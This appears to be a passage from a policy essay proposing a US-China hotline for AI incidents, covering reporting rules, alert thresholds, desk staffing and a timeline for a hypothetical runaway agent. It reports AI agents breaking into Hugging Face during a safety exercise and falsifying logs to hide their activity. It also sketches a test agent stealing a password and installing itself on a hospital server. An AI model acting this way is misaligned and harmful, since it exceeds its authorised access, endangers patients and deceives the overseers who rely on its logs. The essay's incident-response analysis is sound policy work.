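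The promise to deliver messages would be particularly useful in Beijing, where news can fail to pass between hierarchies that do not report to each other. The promise requires a government to get the message to its leader, but the leader can still ignore it.

The memorandum did not oblige either side to send anything. The Accidents Measures Agreement of September 1971 filled that gap with four duties:

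- Each side must immediately report an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war, and must try to make its own weapon harmless.
- It must report at once if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or interference, that could create such a risk.
- It must announce in advance any missile launch that will go beyond its own territory towards the other country.
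- In other unexplained nuclear incidents, it must act so as to avoid misunderstanding, and either side may ask the other for information.

The September 2026 agreement roughly matches the idea of the 1963 US-Soviet hotline, but it lacks the equipment and the promise to deliver messages. Ruhl suggests adding the missing duties through an AI Incidents Measures Agreement, which could also require notice of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI. He thinks the governments could build a new line or agree to discuss AI incidents on the existing ones.

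The nuclear comparison is weak in one respect, because a state knows which warheads it owns and where they are, while an AI agent may be running on rented servers in a third country or may be a modified copy of a model that anyone can download. The country suffering the damage will often notice it first without knowing who is responsible. The right to ask for information, a minor clause in the 1971 agreement, would therefore matter much more for AI. Bessent describes each side warning about its own models but doesn't mention a right to ask for information.

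Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, call in their subtitle for something less formal, "a habit of talking". The institute's CATALINK project aims to build a crisis communications system that would keep working under stress. Milley's calls in 2020 suggest that habit is the better starting point with Beijing. But officials need a reason to talk every week, and written duties, such as advance notice of training runs, would give them one. Ruhl admits that China ignored existing lines during the balloon incident and sees this as a reason to work harder on a shared culture of using them, though Washington has been trying to build one since 1998.

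### What the line would need

Each government can warn the other only about incidents it knows of. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents. Ruhl cited an American executive order that required companies to notify Washington of major training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, passed later that year, requires developers to report most critical safety incidents to state authorities, not the Treasury, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

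China has faster rules for victims. Under regulations in force since November 2025, operators must report a serious cyber incident to the provincial internet regulator within four hours, or to their supervising authority and the police within one hour if the network counts as critical infrastructure. Some Chinese experts would go further with AI. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke, who heads an AI strategy institute, recommended mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. But rules may not be enough. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a system for hospitals to report unusual infections directly to Beijing. In December 2019, hospitals in Wuhan deferred to local officials who kept the first Covid-19 cases out of that system. An engineer whose AI agent has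 escaped would be under similar pressure not to report it.

The governments also need a common threshold for sending a message. Triolo expects the trigger to be an autonomous agent getting into websites or other online resources without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Waiting for harm would mean fewer messages, but the warning would come too late to prevent it. Triolo's threshold would produce more messages, which may be an advantage if regular use keeps the line working. Huxiu cites a British research centre that recorded 306 cases of AI systems slipping out of control in July 2026 alone. If one in a hundred of those had crossed between the United States and China, the desks would have exchanged about three messages that month, which a small staff could manage.

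A sensible compromise would send reports of any unauthorised entry into the other country's networks to the technical desk, and reports of anything involving deaths or nuclear command systems straight to the leaders. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, argues that incidents involving nuclear command and similarly critical infrastructure should go straight to the leaders.

Each desk would need a telephone number, a named head and staff around the clock. Triolo suggests placing technical staff in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Their location matters less than their standing orders, which must let a Chinese duty officer acknowledge an alert, pass technical instructions to the affected network and wake a particular superior, all without asking permission. Otherwise calls on the AI line will have to be booked, as they are on the Defense Telephone Link.

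A fixed form in both languages would save time and leave less room for arguments over words. It could ask for:

- the time of the incident and the addresses of the affected machines
- the name of the system, and whether it is still running
- what the sender has done to stop it
- what the sender asks the recipient to do
- what the sender does not yet know

The form should also state that sending an alert is not an admission of legal or political responsibility. This could make it much easier for either government to send one.

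Tests would have to be more demanding than those of 1963. The Defense Telephone Link passed its test calls too, so a successful test shows only that the equipment works. A better exercise would send a mock alert about a real hospital and measure how long the alert takes to reach that hospital's engineers.

Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. An American alert might reveal an unknown software flaw that the agent exploited, or how much American intelligence can see inside Chinese networks. China might publish the alert as evidence of an American attack, as it has published accusations against the NSA. The desks could limit messages to what the victim needs to find and remove the intruder, and promise to keep them confidential for a fixed period.

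### An American agent in a Chinese hospital

Events in 2026 have made this scenario realistic. In July, agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

In a hypothetical case, an American company is testing an AI agent at 8 a.m. on a Friday in Washington, which in winter is 9 p.m. in Chengdu. The agent looks for extra computing power, uses a stolen password to enter a hospital's network and installs itself on the server that handles prescriptions. The table assumes that the line exists and works well, and shows where that assumption might be wrong.

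| Hour | If the channel works | What could delay it | Design choice that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent takes over the prescription server | Nobody has noticed | Automatic alarms on test systems |
| 1 | The company sees the traffic, stops the agent on its own machines and reports it | A day of legal advice | A one-hour reporting rule, with no penalty for false alarms |
| 2 | The American desk sends an alert | Agencies argue over what to reveal | Standing permission to send the basic form |
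| 2¼ | The Chinese desk acknowledges it | Silence, which lasted about 12 hours in 2001 and 24 in 2009 | A receipt that needs no approval |
| 3 | Chinese engineers disconnect the server | Distrust of American instructions, or a wait for orders | Advance approval for a short list of technical steps |
| 4 | The hospital's own report reaches the provincial regulator | Police find American addresses and report a deliberate attack | Copies of the alert to the police, the regulator and the PLA |
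| 6 | The heads of the two desks speak | Accusations come first | A call at a fixed time after every alert |
| 24 | Both governments make statements | A dispute over fault and apology | Wording agreed in advance |

Each hour matters because the agent can spread. Suppose the number of copies doubles every six hours. If the engineers disconnect the server at hour 3, they have one copy to remove. But if the company spends 24 hours with its lawyers, the agencies in Washington take another 12 to agree on a message, and Beijing takes 12 more to respond, there are 256 copies by hour 48, many of them outside the hospital. The rate is invented, and a real agent would eventually run short of weakly protected machines, but even an agent that spread much more slowly could leave Chinese engineers with several networks to clean.

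In this example, three quarters of the delay occurs on the American side. China's record is a guide only to the last 12 hours, and no agreement with Beijing would shorten the rest. Washington could fix much of the American delay now with a reporting rule and a prepared message.

The step at hour 3 requires the most from China, which might well refuse a software fix from the company responsible. The alert should therefore give facts that Chinese engineers can check themselves, such as the name of the stolen account, the files the agent installed and the addresses it contacts. The engineers can then remove the agent with their own tools.

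The reports at hour 4 could cause more lasting trouble. By then one set of Chinese officials has an American message about an accident, while another has evidence of an intrusion from the United States. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche doubted that either government has a way to "assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway". An early alert would give Beijing some assurance, because a saboteur would not normally report the operation before the victim had noticed it. An alert that arrives after Chinese police have traced the intrusion would look like an excuse.

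The channel works only if Washington never uses it to lie. A government practising deniable sabotage under MAIM would be tempted to report a deliberate attack as an accident, and Beijing would expect it to. After one exposed lie, Beijing would have no reason to trust later alerts. The same problem arises if China asks whether an agent belongs to the United States and an American agency did send it. The desk could refuse to answer, but that would be close to an admission.

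A Chinese AI agent in an American hospital would be a harder case, because Beijing would have to volunteer that one of its companies had caused harm abroad. American hospitals and security agencies would probably notice the agent before any Chinese alert arrived. The right to ask a question might then be the only part of the channel that worked.

### Whether the line would survive a quarrel

An AI line may plausibly do better than the military hotlines because it belongs to economic officials who already talk often, and He Lifeng can make commitments on trade that a Chinese duty officer cannot make on ships. Trade talks have also recovered quickly from serious disputes. Bessent and He met in Geneva in May 2025, only a month after their governments had raised tariffs above 100 per cent. The American accusations of copying did not stop the AI talks in September, and officials kept preparing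 the November round despite the new chip rule. An alert about a runaway agent also gives Beijing information it needs. Triolo expects that the line could remain useful at times of tension.

However, a shared danger does not by itself protect a civilian channel from a political dispute. After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, Beijing suspended climate talks and cooperation on drugs and cross-border crime, along with the military dialogues. Climate talks resumed after about three months, but cooperation on drugs did not resume until late 2023. The cyber working group that China suspended in 2014 had included diplomats and dealt with problems similar to those of the AI channel.

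Placing the AI dialogue inside the trade talks creates another risk. Either Beijing or Washington could withhold the dialogue to gain concessions on tariffs or chips. The current trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

The calm of late 2026 is a poor test of the civilian channel, because military contacts were also improving. Officers from both countries met in Shanghai in the week of the Shenzhen summit to discuss safety at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, the governments had also agreed in September to finish a memorandum on crisis communication, and the American commander in the Pacific had met his Chinese counterpart for the Taiwan area in August, their first in-person talks in two years. Both kinds of channel work when the presidents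 want good relations, but the evidence so far does not show that the civilian one would last longer if they stopped wanting them.

In a serious dispute over Taiwan, Beijing would probably cancel the dialogue's regular meetings, as it has cancelled others, but it would have much less reason to block an alert identifying which server a Chinese hospital should unplug. Getting Beijing to reply, or to admit a problem with a Chinese system, would be considerably harder.

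The governments could prepare for this by keeping the alert desk separate from the dialogue. They could agree that the desk stays open if the meetings are suspended, and that each side will send warnings even if the other has stopped. Washington could commit to sending warnings on its own. A one-way warning has little downside for the United States and might still stop the agent, and Washington could later show when it had sent it.
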